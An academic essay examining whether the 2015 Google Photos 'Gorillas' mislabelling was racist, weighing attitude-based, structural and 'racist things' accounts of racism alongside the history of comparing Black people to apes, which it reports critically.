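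Hernandez, in *The Racial Veil*, uses a passage from the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon against Garcia. Fanon says that when people talk down to a Black man without intending to insult him, the insult lies in exactly that absence of will, in the casualness and in "the ease with which they classify him". Casualness is a fault only in someone who could have been more careful, so although a program classifies people with no effort at all, the criticism applies more naturally to whoever deployed it on photographs of people. Garcia might also accept Fanon's example and say that such casualness is a form of meagre concern.

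In *Is Racism in the "Heart"?* (2002), the philosopher Tommie Shelby objects that it is difficult to identify an attitude as racist without referring to beliefs. Suppose a man hates his neighbour, who is Black. The reason might be a dispute over a fence. To call the hatred racist, we have to say that he hates the neighbour for being Black, and it is hard to say what this could mean unless he has some idea of what Black people are like. Shelby also argues that people can be complicit in racial oppression without hatred or ill will. He sees racism as an ideology, a widely shared set of beliefs that helps keep unjust social relations in place.

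Garcia replies that racism doesn't need any system of beliefs, though he grants that people with racist beliefs are likely to have racist desires too, whichever causes the other. He thinks a belief is racist in a derivative way if someone holds it because of disaffection towards a race. This explains why two people can share a false belief about a group and only one of them be a racist. It doesn't really answer the question about the neighbour, since the disaffection itself has to be about race somehow. In a master's thesis, *The 'Heart' and 'Mind' of Racism*, Tasic (2024) proposes that racism requires both vicious attitudes and false beliefs. That would meet Shelby's objection, but it would also make racism rarer, because people with only one of the two wouldn't count as racist. This would exclude the boxing coach, as well as an indifferent manager with no theories about race.

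### From belief to bias

On the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's account, as Scott summarises it, racists believe that races have inherited essences that help determine their moral worth, and they keep believing this despite the evidence. By that standard the Google case looks innocent, because an image classifier has no beliefs about moral worth, and engineers who apologise and start repairs within hours are at least not ignoring the evidence about their software. Appiah's standard would also excuse the manager who doesn't care.

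Scott thinks it excuses too many people. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that whites are the superior race is a white supremacist, even if that falls short of outright belief. Scott also wouldn't excuse someone who won't say he believes Black people are violent but says that they "kind of seem to be". Fear of a group can be racist too. Racists don't have to be irrational, either. If a child grows up in an isolated community where family and teachers are all racists, and never meets counter-evidence, the child may form racist beliefs by reasonable steps. A classifier's training is rather like that childhood. If most of the captions in its training data contain a slur, a classifier that reproduces the slur has generalised correctly from that data.

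Scott instead defines racist attitudes by what they do. They are attitudes about racial groups that distort a person's other thoughts, feelings or perceptions about those groups. They are also at least partly cognitive, meaning that they represent the groups in some way. Hatred, fear, desires and beliefs can all qualify. How racist a person is depends on how many such attitudes he has and how serious they are. A few minor prejudices might make him "a little bit racist" without making him a racist, but one visceral hatred would be enough to make him one.

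To illustrate the need for an attitude, Scott describes a nervous white cyclist who keeps swerving onto the pavement and hitting pedestrians. Everyone he has hit is Black because the neighbourhood is mostly Black, but he would have hit just as many people in a white neighbourhood. He may be reckless, but he isn't a racist. The image models that researchers have tested do make errors that vary with skin tone, so they are closer to another of Scott's cyclists, who owns a failing coffee shop and deliberately hits people carrying Starbucks cups. His victims all happen to be Black, because carrying the cups goes with race in his neighbourhood, but their race isn't why he hits them. The models might likewise be responding to dark pixels rather than to race.

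Scott limits his account to persons, so it does not support the argument that nothing in the Google case was racist. He says that we judge an algorithm by its outcomes, and that if its effects are racially biased, we need not consider anything else. We judge symbols by their history and associations. Judging people by their outcomes as well would come uncomfortably close to treating them as tools. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025) make a comparable proposal about discrimination in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*. They argue that wrongful cases share the flaw of being biased, which is a mistake in a more general sense than a moral wrong.

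So Scott, who wants accounts of racism to focus on the mind again, still rejects the first premise for automated systems, which are the case at issue. A defender of the premise might reply that he has used one word for two things, and that an algorithm with biased effects isn't guilty of anything. Those who worry that the concept of racism is being stretched too far would probably agree. Scott can answer that both cases involve bias and only the norms differ, since we expect people to think and feel accurately about others and expect a machine to work equally well for everyone. The models in Meta's tests do badly by his outcome standard, but Google's 2015 classifier remains uncertain because its error rates aren't public.

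### The man who was hurt at the zoo

Scott (2026), in *Racist perception*, considers a case that closely resembles the folder. After a traumatic incident at a zoo, a man hallucinates ape-like features on random strangers, some of whom are Black. Scott thinks these perceptions need not be racist, even though a racist might see exactly the same thing. They would be racist if the man saw apes because he generally regarded Black people as more ape-like.

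Making someone racist is different from manifesting racism. Hatred of a racial group makes a person racist. If it leads him to hate a particular Black colleague, his hatred of the colleague manifests his racism, although other people might hate the same colleague for innocent reasons. Scott argues that perceptions can manifest racism but can't make someone racist, so whether a perception is racist depends on how it came about. If a trickster projects the image of a gun into a Black man's hand, the onlookers who see a gun don't become any more racist. But a policeman who sees a gun there because he hates or fears Black people has had a racist perception.

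Scott tests this against the cases of two other policemen. One has random glitches that make him hallucinate a banana one day, a teacup the next and then a gun, which happens to appear in a Black person's hand. The other was so traumatised by a shooting that he regularly sees guns in people's hands, whatever their race. Neither man's perception is racist. But a perception might be racist even if it is accurate, as when a stereotype leads someone to see a blurry object in a Black man's hand as a chicken leg and it really is one.

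On the public evidence from 2015, a classifier could be like the man from the zoo. The mislabelled pictures came from one concert, and Flickr's software had recently tagged a white woman as an ape. But the man hallucinates about strangers at random, whereas the image models in Meta's later study made such errors far more often with dark-skinned people. A closer parallel would be a man whose trauma left him sensitive to dark colouring, so that he sees apes mainly in Black strangers. He has no opinions or feelings about race, but his mistakes correlate with it. Scott excuses the original man partly because his hallucinations have nothing to do with race, so that verdict does not apply to the second man.

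Scott does discuss biases that distort perception without starting from any attitude that represents race. His examples include Johnson's "truly implicit" bias and a perceptual system that exposure has tuned better to some racial groups than to others. He leaves open whether such biases can produce racist perceptions. They can't if racist attitudes have to be about race. He was more definite in his 2025 paper, where he said that a racist attitude must represent race but can do so loosely, as when a bias works as though it contained a stereotype.

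On that looser standard, the two explanations of the label again lead to different answers. A program trained on few dark-skinned faces resembles a person who grew up among pale people and is bad at telling other faces apart, and nothing in it amounts to an idea about Black people. Scott says that a tendency to miss dark-skinned people in dark places shouldn't count as a sign of racism on any theory. Zunger's remark about faces that the software failed to detect describes something similar, though missing a face is a smaller mistake than labeling it a gorilla. But a program that has learned the insult from captions works as though it contained the comparison. If a program can contain a stereotype that nobody wrote into it, we should expect to find one in a program like this.

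The learned association also exposes the gap in the original argument. Scott requires racism to cause a perception in the right way. If a man's racial hatred leads a bystander to throw a brick at him, and the man then comes to hate the bystander, his old hatred has caused the new one, but the new one doesn't manifest it. The path from a racist caption to a label is long and involves a lot of arithmetic, but it doesn't seem accidental in this way, because it passes along the comparison with an ape. One could therefore accept that racism is a fault of mind, that the classifier has no mind and that the engineers were blameless, and still say that the label manifested the racism of the people who wrote the captions. In Google's case, though, the evidence points more towards missing pictures than racist captions.

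Scott also describes "racist tells", which are strong evidence of racism even if they aren't racist themselves. His example is the remark "I've never met a friendly African", which might come from someone who has never met any Africans. A marked tendency to misperceive people of one race can also be a tell, and he thinks a good theory of racism should explain why. He argues that Garcia's and Appiah's accounts cannot, because many mental states can distort what people see, and only a few of them are ill will or stubborn belief. On those accounts, a pattern of mistakes would be poor evidence of racism.

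This objection seems hasty, because the number of possible causes is little evidence of how often each occurs. If a man keeps seeing apes in Black faces, contempt is a more likely cause than an error in an old textbook. Scott's point is stronger for weapons, since an ordinary false stereotype could explain why someone sees a gun. But no pattern of mistakes is evidence of contempt in a classifier, because we already know it has none. The pattern might be evidence about the people who supplied its pictures and words. Some people who called the folder racist may have made an inference that would have been sound if a person had sorted the photographs.

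### Implicit bias and the threshold for calling someone racist

Many engineers believe in equality but have biases they don't endorse, which puts them between the engineer who despises Black people and the engineer with no racial attitudes at all. In *Am I a Racist?*, Levy (2017) asks whether such people are racists. Levy himself shows moderate bias on the implicit association test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. Most white Americans are quicker when Black faces share a key with words like "cancer" than with words like "puppy".

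Levy considers the question under the three standards that philosophers have used for individual racism: belief, behaviour and feeling. Implicit attitudes fall somewhere between beliefs and associations. In one experiment, people preferred a drink sweetened from a jar labelled as sugar to one from a jar labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The word "poison" seems to have affected their preference despite the "not", which would hardly happen if the preference came from a proper belief.

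One review of the research found a correlation of 0.148 between scores on the test and discriminatory behaviour. Squaring this shows that the scores account for about 2.2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A rival review found a correlation of 0.236, or about 5.6 per cent. Explicit attitudes predict behaviour much better. The feelings involved are also mild. A person who is slightly anxious around someone can still wish him well, which is difficult for a person who hates him.

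On each standard, Levy's answer to whether a sincere egalitarian is racist is a resounding "no" based on the person's explicit attitudes and a weak, tentative "yes" based on their implicit ones. To Levy, such a person is perhaps "a little bit racist". Garcia denies even that, describing implicit bias as a mere association of concepts that involves no stance against a race. Levy thinks this is probably wrong about people, since their implicit attitudes play some part in reasoning. Garcia's description fits a simple image classifier much better. If so, the program doesn't meet the conditions for even Levy's tentative "yes". It doesn't meet those for his resounding "no" either, because that answer depends on a sincere belief in equality, which the program also lacks. Levy's scale was made for people and may not apply sensibly to a classifier.

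It does help with the engineers. If they had the usual biases, and this is why nobody noticed how few Black faces were in the program's training data, Levy would call them a little bit racist at most, and any racism the folder derived from them would be correspondingly slight. The correlations also make it risky to assume that their biases had this effect. Levy points out that small effects can matter a lot when they add up over a large population, or when one decision has large consequences, as the decision to release an app does. But a bias that might have changed one decision is almost impossible to detect afterwards.

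We also risk attributing too much to unconscious bias. West (2026), in *Studying the science of racism*, criticises such explanations and remarks on "the apparent lack of any actual racists" in a world where racism is measurable almost everywhere. Levy reports that the share of white Southerners who said they wouldn't vote for a Black presidential candidate fell from 48 per cent in 1972 to 6 per cent in 2010. He accepts that some people hide their views, but argues that their reluctance to admit them is a sign of real change. That seems right about society as a whole, but it is less helpful with a particular group of engineers, who would have good reason to say the acceptable thing whether or not they believed it.

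## The argument that racism lies in social structures and things

White Americans express much less open racism to survey researchers than they did in the 1970s, but some racial inequalities have hardly changed. Cabezas, in *Is Affirmative Action Racist?*, notes that the Black unemployment rate had been about twice the white rate for at least six decades. Structural accounts of racism start from facts like this. If institutions can keep a group at a disadvantage without much hatred from anyone, then what Google's engineers felt matters less than whether the "Gorillas" folder, or the program behind it, is part of a system that does this.

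### Institutional racism

The phrase "institutional racism" comes from the Black Power movement. Stokely Carmichael, who later took the name Kwame Ture, used the idea in a speech at Berkeley in October 1966, and Sealing's reference article on the speech, *Black Power*, notes that he often gets the credit for coining the term. Ture and Hamilton (1967) gave the classic statement a year later in their book *Black Power*, using two examples from Birmingham, Alabama. They called it individual racism when white terrorists bomb a Black church and kill children, an act most people deplore. They called it institutional racism when 500 Black babies die in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care, which no one can be filmed causing.

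Ture and Hamilton define racism as basing decisions and policies on race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group". They say that institutional racism also depends on attitudes: a widespread feeling that whites are better, and the willingness of respectable people who would never plant a bomb to keep supporting the officials responsible. By their definition the folder was probably not racist, since nobody is known to have chosen it for that purpose. Later writers dropped the requirement of purpose. Matthew (2022), in *Against ‘institutional racism’*, quotes the philosopher Gertrude Ezorsky, who applies the term to a firm that uses a race-neutral practice with an adverse impact on Black people as a group.

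Tommie Shelby, who regards racism as an ideology, allowed for both ideas in a 2016 book. He calls an institution intrinsically racist if the racism is in its goals, its rules or the way its staff apply the rules. Cabezas gives the example of the police department in Ferguson, Missouri, where, according to the US Justice Department, officers followed an unwritten rule of treating Black citizens as criminals. An extrinsically racist institution has neutral rules, but their effects fall heavily on a racial group that is already unfairly disadvantaged.

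The usual example of extrinsic racism is word-of-mouth hiring, in which a firm fills jobs by asking its employees whom they know, perhaps only to save on advertising. Suppose that 95 per cent of the staff are white and 5 per cent Black, that the town is 70 per cent white and 30 per cent Black, and that 90 per cent of the people whom employees recommend are of their own race. Out of 100 recommendations, 14 (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9) will go to Black candidates, which is less than half their share of the town.

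Testing an app on one's own staff can work in the same way. African Americans made up 2 per cent of Google's employees in 2015. If the company had picked 50 employees at random to try the photo feature, the chance that none was Black would have been 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Nobody outside Google knows how it chose its testers, but a neutral rule could easily have produced a test with hardly any dark-skinned faces. Shelby's category of extrinsic racism can cover such a rule, whereas an attitude account applies only if a tester had a racist attitude.

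Cabezas thinks Shelby's category of extrinsic racism covers too much. Shelby calls an institution extrinsically racist if it perpetuates the effects of racism and thereby encourages racist attitudes. Critics of affirmative action, which gives some preference to disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions, say it breeds resentment and reinforces stereotypes. If they are right, a policy meant to repair racial injustice would be racist by Shelby's definition.

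To avoid this result, Cabezas's *Is Conceptual Inflation a Problem for a Theory of Institutional Racism?* sets two conditions for calling an institution racist because of its effects. The institution must reliably help to reproduce a system of racial oppression, and racist ideology must legitimise it by making its results look fair or natural. Word-of-mouth hiring meets both conditions if people believe that society already treats everyone alike and that Black applicants who don't get jobs must lack motivation. Affirmative action fails the second condition because people who hold those beliefs generally oppose it.

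The folder also fails this condition, because nobody defended it, including Google. Google's testing and hiring are more likely to meet it, at least if people in the industry explained the shortage of Black engineers as the natural result of hiring the best applicants. Cabezas's conditions therefore allow for racism in how the company worked, but they give little support to calling the label itself racist.

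### Racist things

In *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* (2017), the philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that Shelby concentrates too much on beliefs. She describes racism as a set of practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions that reinforce one another. If material conditions are part of racism, some objects may be too. Liao and Huebner argue in *Oppressive Things* that there are racist things as well as racist beliefs and policies.

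Their main example is the Shirley card. For many years, photo labs that printed Kodak film checked their colours against a picture of a woman with ivory skin, brown hair and red lipstick. The first model was called Shirley. A technician printed her picture first and adjusted the colours until she looked right. Other pale people then looked right too, but darker skin often came out over-saturated or under-lit. In practice, a picture of one woman set the standard for how skin ought to look.

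Chemists could have designed film for a wider range of skin tones, but the industry did not treat people of colour as customers who mattered. From the 1960s Kodak studied local preferences and released different films and different Shirleys for different markets. The pictures improved, though a bias towards light skin remained. Even so, video engineers at two American television networks told the researcher Lorna Roth that colour balance was purely a matter of physics.

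The other example is a soap dispenser. In a 2015 video, T. J. Fitzpatrick shows a dispenser in his hotel that works for a light-skinned friend but does not respond to his own dark hand. The device sends out infrared light and responds to the light that bounces back, and lighter skin reflects more.

Someone could object that these devices are biased only in the way that a weighted coin is biased. Liao and Huebner accept that many biases are harmless. Right-handed scissors favour right-handed people and belong to a world that treats them as normal, but left-handed people in the United States today are not an oppressed group, so the scissors aren't oppressive. A thing is racist when it is congruent with a system of racial oppression, and congruence has three conditions:

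1. The thing is biased in the same direction as other manifestations of the system.
2. It is causally embedded in the system.
3. The causal connections run both ways. Racist thinking and racist social structures help to produce the thing, and the thing in turn guides and constrains them.

The requirement of two-way influence excludes some objects that most people would call racist. A mammy jar, a kitchen jar shaped like a caricatured Black servant, met all three conditions when it sat on a counter in the segregated South. A jar hidden in an attic and forgotten still expresses racism, but Liao and Huebner say it is no longer a racist thing in their sense because it no longer influences anybody.

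Their evidence for such influence is uneven. For film, they quote the writer Syreeta McFadden, who found colour photographs of brown skin so bad that she began to avoid group pictures. They say much less about how a soap dispenser would change anyone's attitudes, so it seems a weaker example by their own standard. They also cite research in which no technique for reducing people's implicit bias worked for longer than 24 hours. That result is consistent with people's surroundings restoring their biases, but also with the techniques being weak.

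Liao and Huebner use "bias" for something that reliably produces a certain outcome, so we can't tell from a single folder whether the photo label meets the condition about direction, even though it put Black people among the apes. The classifier is a better candidate, but without Google's error rates we can only guess from later image models that it was biased in this way.

Under both main explanations of the error, the classifier would be embedded in a racist system. If its developers collected too few dark-skinned faces because they were mostly thinking of pale users, its fault arose in much the same way as film's did. If it learned the comparison from insulting captions, the connection is more direct. The classifier would fail the condition only if the error was a fluke, such as an odd effect of the lighting at one concert.

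The classifier meets the criterion of two-way influence least well. A popular app that kept labelling people like this for years might well drive some of them away from photographs, as bad film drove McFadden away. But Google Photos had been available for about a month, and Google removed the label within about a day of Alciné's post. We know of no racist belief or practice that the folder strengthened. Liao and Huebner treat racism in things as a matter of degree, so they could call the classifier slightly racist, and much more racist if Google had not removed the label.

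Liao and Huebner wrote about physical objects, though they see obvious parallels with algorithms. Lin and Huang (2025), in *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things*, extend the idea to AI systems. They think these systems can treat a dominant group as normal through their content, their performance or their style, such as the accent of a synthetic voice. The gorilla label involves both content and performance. Lin and Huang think AI systems are more worrying because they look neutral, are spreading quickly and are often similar, so the same fault can turn up in many products. They also argue that a system can be oppressive even if it benefits the oppressed group. Liao and Huebner give an example that bears on the obvious remedy for the Google error. Training a program to recognise Black faces as well as white ones may leave Black people worse off if the police use the program for surveillance.

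### Whether an algorithm can be racist by itself

In 2009, Wanda Zamen, who is white, and Desi Cryer, who is Black, made a video showing a Hewlett-Packard webcam that followed her face but not his. Cryer joked that the company's computers were racist. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, use the case to ask whether an algorithm can be racist in itself or only in a particular setting. They use "algorithm" in the narrow computer science sense of a finite procedure that turns an input into an output, distinct from any program or machine that carries it out.

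Sandvig and colleagues imagine a surveillance system that picks out people at an airport for a human operator to look at. In one version, the algorithm finds people by searching for pixels within a fixed range of skin colours. If we judge it by its consequences, we can't call it racist until we know what the system is for and where it runs. Even daylight matters, so the same procedure might have racist results in Finland but not in Singapore. But some people think it is always wrong to take race into account. By that rule, the algorithm is racist wherever it runs, even if it harms nobody. Sandvig and colleagues don't accept the rule, but they think it reasonable to judge algorithms by rules as well as by results.

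In another version, the algorithm learns from examples which people to pick out. If a racist operator supplied the examples, the algorithm can learn a rule about race that nobody wrote down, much as Johnson's programs acquire stereotypes. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that whoever installs such a system may have a duty to check the examples first. Because an algorithm has no intentions, they don't think it makes sense to judge it by its character.

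The consequences of the photo classifier depend on its setting. If a zoo used it to sort an archive of animal pictures with no people in them, it would insult nobody. Nor would it break a rule against considering race, because there is no evidence that it had a category for race. Such a rule could even make the classifier harder to repair, since engineers have to know which faces are dark-skinned before they can compare the errors. A more useful rule would be never to show an ape label on a picture that might contain a person. An algorithm that broke this rule would be faulty in any country, but we would need a further fact about society to explain why the fault was racist.

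### Social impact and the kinds of thing that can be racist

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, look for that further fact in the position of the people the error affects. Many researchers try to make algorithms fair by achieving parity, meaning that some measure of performance is the same for every group. One difficulty is that there are many such measures. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was equally accurate for Black and white people, but it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

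Kassam and Marino argue that the same errors can harm one racial group more than another. They think it could be right to require stronger evidence before a program classes a Black suspect as dangerous, because wrongful imprisonment does more harm to a community that the police already treat harshly. On their view, using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the existing hierarchy among racial groups.

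Their objection to parity applies well to photo labels. Suppose a program has perfect parity because it labels one in every 100,000 pictures of people "gorilla", whatever the person's colour. Many white users would show the mistake to their friends as a joke, but for a Black user it would be a familiar racist insult. Equal error rates would not make the program equally good for both.

The positive part of their proposal is harder to apply. Kassam and Marino were thinking of prison sentences, jobs and insurance, where a bad prediction can take away someone's liberty or a lot of their money. A photo label could add to stratification only by lowering the standing of Black people, and nobody has measured whether the 2015 label did so. Kassam and Marino point out, however, that algorithms work on a large scale, so a fault can do more harm than one person's bad decision.

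The list of things that might be racist now includes a police department, a hiring rule, a roll of film, a procedure and the use of a procedure. *That's (Also) Racist! Entity Type Pluralism, Responsibility, and Liberatory Norms*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, defends such lists. It argues that individualists and structuralists both wrongly assume that only certain kinds of entity can be racist. Its alternative, entity type pluralism, is the view that the word "racist" applies to entities of many types, including norms, policies and institutions as well as people.

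If this is right, we can call a label racist without making a category mistake or first tracing the racism to a person. But this shows only that a label could be racist. A person, a diet and a complexion can all be healthy, but we have to check each in a different way. The dissertation therefore goes on to examine when and why the word "racist" applies to particular entities.

### The charge of conceptual inflation

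Critics reply that a word with so many uses will soon be of little use. The sociologist Robert Miles called the problem "conceptual inflation", and several philosophers have taken up the phrase. Jorge Garcia, who holds that racism is a vice in people's hearts, objects to talk of "racist impact". Cabezas reports that Garcia thinks such talk confuses racism with the results of past racism, which differ from it as a war's lingering effects differ from the war.

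Lawrence Blum has a more practical worry about using the word "racism" too widely. In *I'm Not a Racist, But…*, he wants to keep it for the gravest racial wrongs, which he thinks all involve either treating a racial group as inferior or hating it. He mentions a white girl in Virginia who said it was racist for an African American teacher to wear African clothes. When people have no other word for a racial wrong, he argues, they exaggerate small wrongs to get attention, or dismiss them because they fall short of racism. He adds that many white people are so afraid of being called racist that they stop talking about race with anyone who might accuse them.

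Blum's test case is seniority, the rule that the most recently hired workers are the first to lose their jobs. Employers used to exclude Black workers, so Black workers have often served for less time and are more likely to lose their jobs when a firm cuts staff. But the rule also protects all workers from arbitrary managers. Blum fears that people who call it institutional racism will condemn it before weighing its benefits. He would instead say that it perpetuates racial injustice, and would modify it to protect some minority jobs. He thinks firms should generally give up word-of-mouth hiring, but he doesn't want to call that racist either unless they use it to keep Black people out.

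Blum's strictness about institutions does little to help Google's defenders, because he judges symbols and images, like the team logo, by how they portray a group. He could therefore say that Google's testing was careless but not racist, and that the folder was racist if an automatic label counts as a portrayal. Cabezas's conditions lead to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the testing might be racist and the folder probably isn't.

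Miles himself points out that word-of-mouth hiring can also shut out women, or Irish or Jewish people, and asks why we should call it racism in particular. He also thinks defining racism by its consequences lets researchers avoid the difficult job of finding out what causes them.

Matthew develops this complaint into a general case against "institutional racism". He accepts Shelby's intrinsic kind, such as apartheid, and rejects the extrinsic kind. He argues that racial disparities have many sources, and that they don't all deserve the same judgement. If one group is younger on average than another, for instance, its members will tend to have less work experience and lower incomes. He also argues that passing on the effects of an injustice isn't always unjust. He imagines a pupil, Sally, whose bad primary school has left her poorly prepared. Her good grades get her into a demanding secondary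 school, which teaches and marks her impartially, and she falls further behind. It isn't clear that the secondary school acts unjustly, even though it perpetuates an injustice.

Matthew's main objection is that something must make a racist institution racist, and unequal effects can't be enough. If a small asteroid destroyed the part of town where a disadvantaged racial group lives, the damage would be unequal, but nobody would call it racism. He also discusses laws that forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. Legislators passed these laws partly to help Black men find work, but the laws seem to have done the opposite, because some employers who could no longer see an applicant's record used race to guess at it. He thinks it implausible to call these laws racist.

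If the 2015 error was a fluke, it was rather like the asteroid. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training pictures would be different, because people choose those pictures. Matthew might still ask whether the developers' reasons had anything to do with race. He says that even someone who adopted a neutral rule without bias may be open to the charge of intrinsic racism if their response to learning of its unequal effect depends on who suffers it. Google's quick apology counts in its favour on this test, but it is little evidence of how hard the company worked on the underlying problem afterwards.

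### The explanatory defence

Cabezas agrees that consequences alone can't make an institution racist. He requires that racist ideology legitimise the institution, which is intended to supply what Matthew says is missing. This requirement excludes the asteroid, and presumably the laws on criminal records, which were meant to reduce racial inequality.

He also thinks that critics such as Blum and Garcia expect the wrong thing from the concept. They use "racist" mainly to condemn, while he uses it mainly to explain. When he calls an institution racist because of its effects, he means that it helps explain why racial inequality persists, and that we can understand how only by looking at the rest of the system. Word-of-mouth hiring would do little racial harm in a town where Black and white people had the same friends. Segregation makes the practice's effects unequal, and the belief that hiring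 is already fair discourages people from changing it.

This also lets him answer Miles, since a practice can belong to more than one system and be both racist and sexist. He replies to Blum that "racist" in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't settle what we should do, so seniority might be racist and still worth keeping.

That last reply has a drawback, because most people would hear "racist but worth keeping" as a provocation, and Blum's phrase "perpetuates racial injustice" makes much the same causal claim without provoking anyone. Cabezas can say that his word draws attention to how the parts of the system support one another. Social scientists would have to determine whether they do so in a given case, and Cabezas admits that institutions may turn out not to be the best explanation of racial inequality.

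If Google's error came from the way the industry works, as a structural explanation holds, similar errors should turn up at other companies and fall mostly on dark-skinned people. Facebook's "Primates" prompt in 2021 and Meta's tests of image models fit this prediction well, though Flickr's tagging of a white woman as an ape fits less well. The evidence is not decisive, because the merely visual explanation predicts much the same errors in any company and any society.

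The visual explanation doesn't cover how such a program reached the public. If the two former employees were right about the training pictures and the testing, we also need to know something about whom the industry hired and whom it pictured as its customers. It is reasonable to call that pattern "racist" if racial ideas helped to keep it in place, but if haste was the only cause, calling it "careless" explains just as much.

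### One label or a pattern

Structural accounts define racism by its contribution to a large system, and a single folder in one man's account contributes almost nothing. Cabezas considers a similar case, in which a professor keeps mixing up the names of his two Black students. On its own, this looks like a nearly harmless slight. But if campus security constantly harasses Black students and other teachers keep questioning their ability, the mistake is part of a pattern that does them serious harm.

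The pattern makes the professor's mistake worse for the students, because slights add up. It doesn't follow that his mistake helps sustain the system, which might be just as strong if he had got the names right. Likewise, Alciné's folder could hurt him more because of everything else that Black people have to put up with, and still have no measurable effect on racial inequality.

One solution is to judge the classifier instead of the single label. Cabezas says an institution must contribute "reliably", and he explains that a police department with a rule of racial profiling will produce the same conduct whoever fills the job. A program is even more uniform because every user gets the same one. If it mislabeled one in 100,000 photographs of Black people and users uploaded 500 million such photographs, it would produce 5,000 wrong labels, even though most users would never see one. Nobody outside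 Google knows the real figures.

Judging the classifier by what it tends to do also avoids an odd result. The folder became influential only because Alciné posted a screenshot, which appalled most of the people who saw it, and the publicity may well have made companies more careful. If we counted only this label's actual effects, we might have to conclude that it reduced racism overall and was therefore less racist than an identical label that nobody reported.

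The same reasoning applies to Google's repair. Removing the word "gorilla" stopped the insult for every user at once, but did not by itself enable the program to tell dark-skinned people from gorillas. If the confusion remained, it was like the jar in the attic, since no user could encounter it. By Liao and Huebner's conditions, the classifier would then have stopped being a racist thing, at least in this respect, before anyone had corrected the fault that produced the label.

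## The history of comparing Black people to apes

Europeans and Americans have likened Black people to apes for centuries, often to defend slavery or colonial rule. Scholars call this simianisation, a form of dehumanisation, which means regarding or portraying people as less than human. Because of this history, it mattered that Google Photos put Alciné and his friend in a folder headed "Gorillas" rather than, say, "Seals". "Seals" would have been just as wrong, but probably nobody would have called it racist.

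### Early travellers and naturalists

Comparing people to apes was an insult before it became connected with Africa. The Conversation's *Comparing black people to monkeys has a long dark simian history*, an essay by the sociologist Wulf Hund and the philosopher Charles Mills, notes that two Church Fathers compared pagans to monkeys. Medieval Christians treated apes as figures of the devil and of lust. In the sixteenth century, writers began to connect these ideas with Africa. The French political theorist Jean Bodin described the land south of the Sahara as a breeding ground for monsters born of humans and animals. In 1570 Antonio de Torquemada told of a Portuguese woman, exiled to Africa, who had children by an ape. In 1689 John Locke repeated the claim that women had conceived by drills, a kind of West African monkey, with the caution "if history lie not".

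These stories don't show that Europeans generally thought of Africans as apelike. The historian Stephanie Camp, in *Early European Views of African Bodies*, writes that early modern travellers did not consistently generalise about Africans. She quotes William Smith, who admired an African woman's soft skin and "exact Symmetry" in his 1744 book about a voyage to Guinea. But the same book also describes sailors tormenting a captive chimpanzee. When the enslaved man who looked after the animal rebuked one of them, the sailor asked whether the man would like his "country-woman" for a wife. The man answered that the chimpanzee was a white woman, and a fit wife for the sailor.

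Naturalists of the time had trouble telling kinds of apes apart, and some were unsure how to distinguish apes from people. In 1699 the anatomist Edward Tyson published his dissection of an infant chimpanzee. A merchant ship had reportedly brought it from Angola the year before, according to George Washington University's *Annotated Bibliography of Reports of Dissections of Great Apes* (2021). Tyson called it both a "pygmie" and an "orang-outang", a Malay term for "man of the woods" that Europeans applied to all great apes. Ancient authors had described pygmies as a nation of very small people. The National Humanities Center's *Humans and Humanists (and Scientists)* (2010) quotes a claim from the end of the eighteenth century that this supposed nation was "nothing more than a species of apes".

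### The defence of slavery

In 1772 Lord Mansfield, an English judge, ruled that nobody could send James Somerset, an enslaved man in England, to Jamaica against his will. Slave owners could no longer rely on the law to protect what they regarded as their property, and they needed another justification for slavery. *Edward Long and Other Animals* (Ellis, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes how Edward Long, a planter who had returned to England in 1769 after eleven years in Jamaica, tried to supply one. In his *History of Jamaica* (1774), he argued that Africans were closer to orangutans than to white men.

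Long denied that anatomy, speech or reason clearly separated humans from animals. He instead placed all creatures on a scale, the "great chain of being", on which each had its proper place. He divided humankind into several species and ranked Africans lowest among them, next to the orangutan. He thought that if nature had made them for that place, enslaving them was as natural as keeping cattle.

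The French naturalist Buffon, from whom Long took much of his material, had already given a good reason to reject this: people of all races can have fertile children together, so they belong to one species. Long replied that people of mixed race were less fertile, and claimed to have seen this in Jamaica. Yet *Edward Long*, a set of extracts and commentary in the online collection Theories of Race, shows that he also described in detail how the descendants of a Black woman and a white man could count as white after three generations.

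The historian Silvia Sebastiani argues that writers in this period humanised the orangutan while dehumanising part of humankind. Long's book is a clear example. He repeats Buffon's account of an ape in Paris that unfolded its napkin, poured its own tea and drank wine in moderation. A few pages earlier, he says that Africans have "no moral sensations" and drink to excess.

But Long's theory classed Africans as human beings of a lower species, not literally as apes. When the abolitionist Granville Sharp accused planters of regarding enslaved people as no better than horses or dogs, Long answered that planters "do not want to be told, that their Negroes are human creatures", meaning that they already knew it.

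Some contemporaries recognized that Long's argument served to defend slavery. The Dutch anatomist Peter Camper reported in 1779 that the orangutan's vocal organs made speech impossible, which gave Long's opponents a physical difference between orangutans and humans to cite. In 1789 the abolitionist William Dickson set out to overthrow what he called "the orang outang system". Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, mocked pro-slavery writers as "Orang Otan philosophers". Meanwhile, Long's passage on Africans reached American readers in 1788, when a magazine reprinted it.

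### Race science and colonial rule

By the middle of the nineteenth century, the comparison was part of respectable science. Josiah Nott and George Gliddon's *Types of Mankind* (1854) included drawings of Black people beside chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, cited by Hund and Mills, called it the leading American text on racial differences. Nott and Gliddon believed that the races had separate origins. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) undermined that belief but didn't end the ranking of races. Racists who now had to accept that everyone was related to apes could claim that Black people were more closely related to them than others were.

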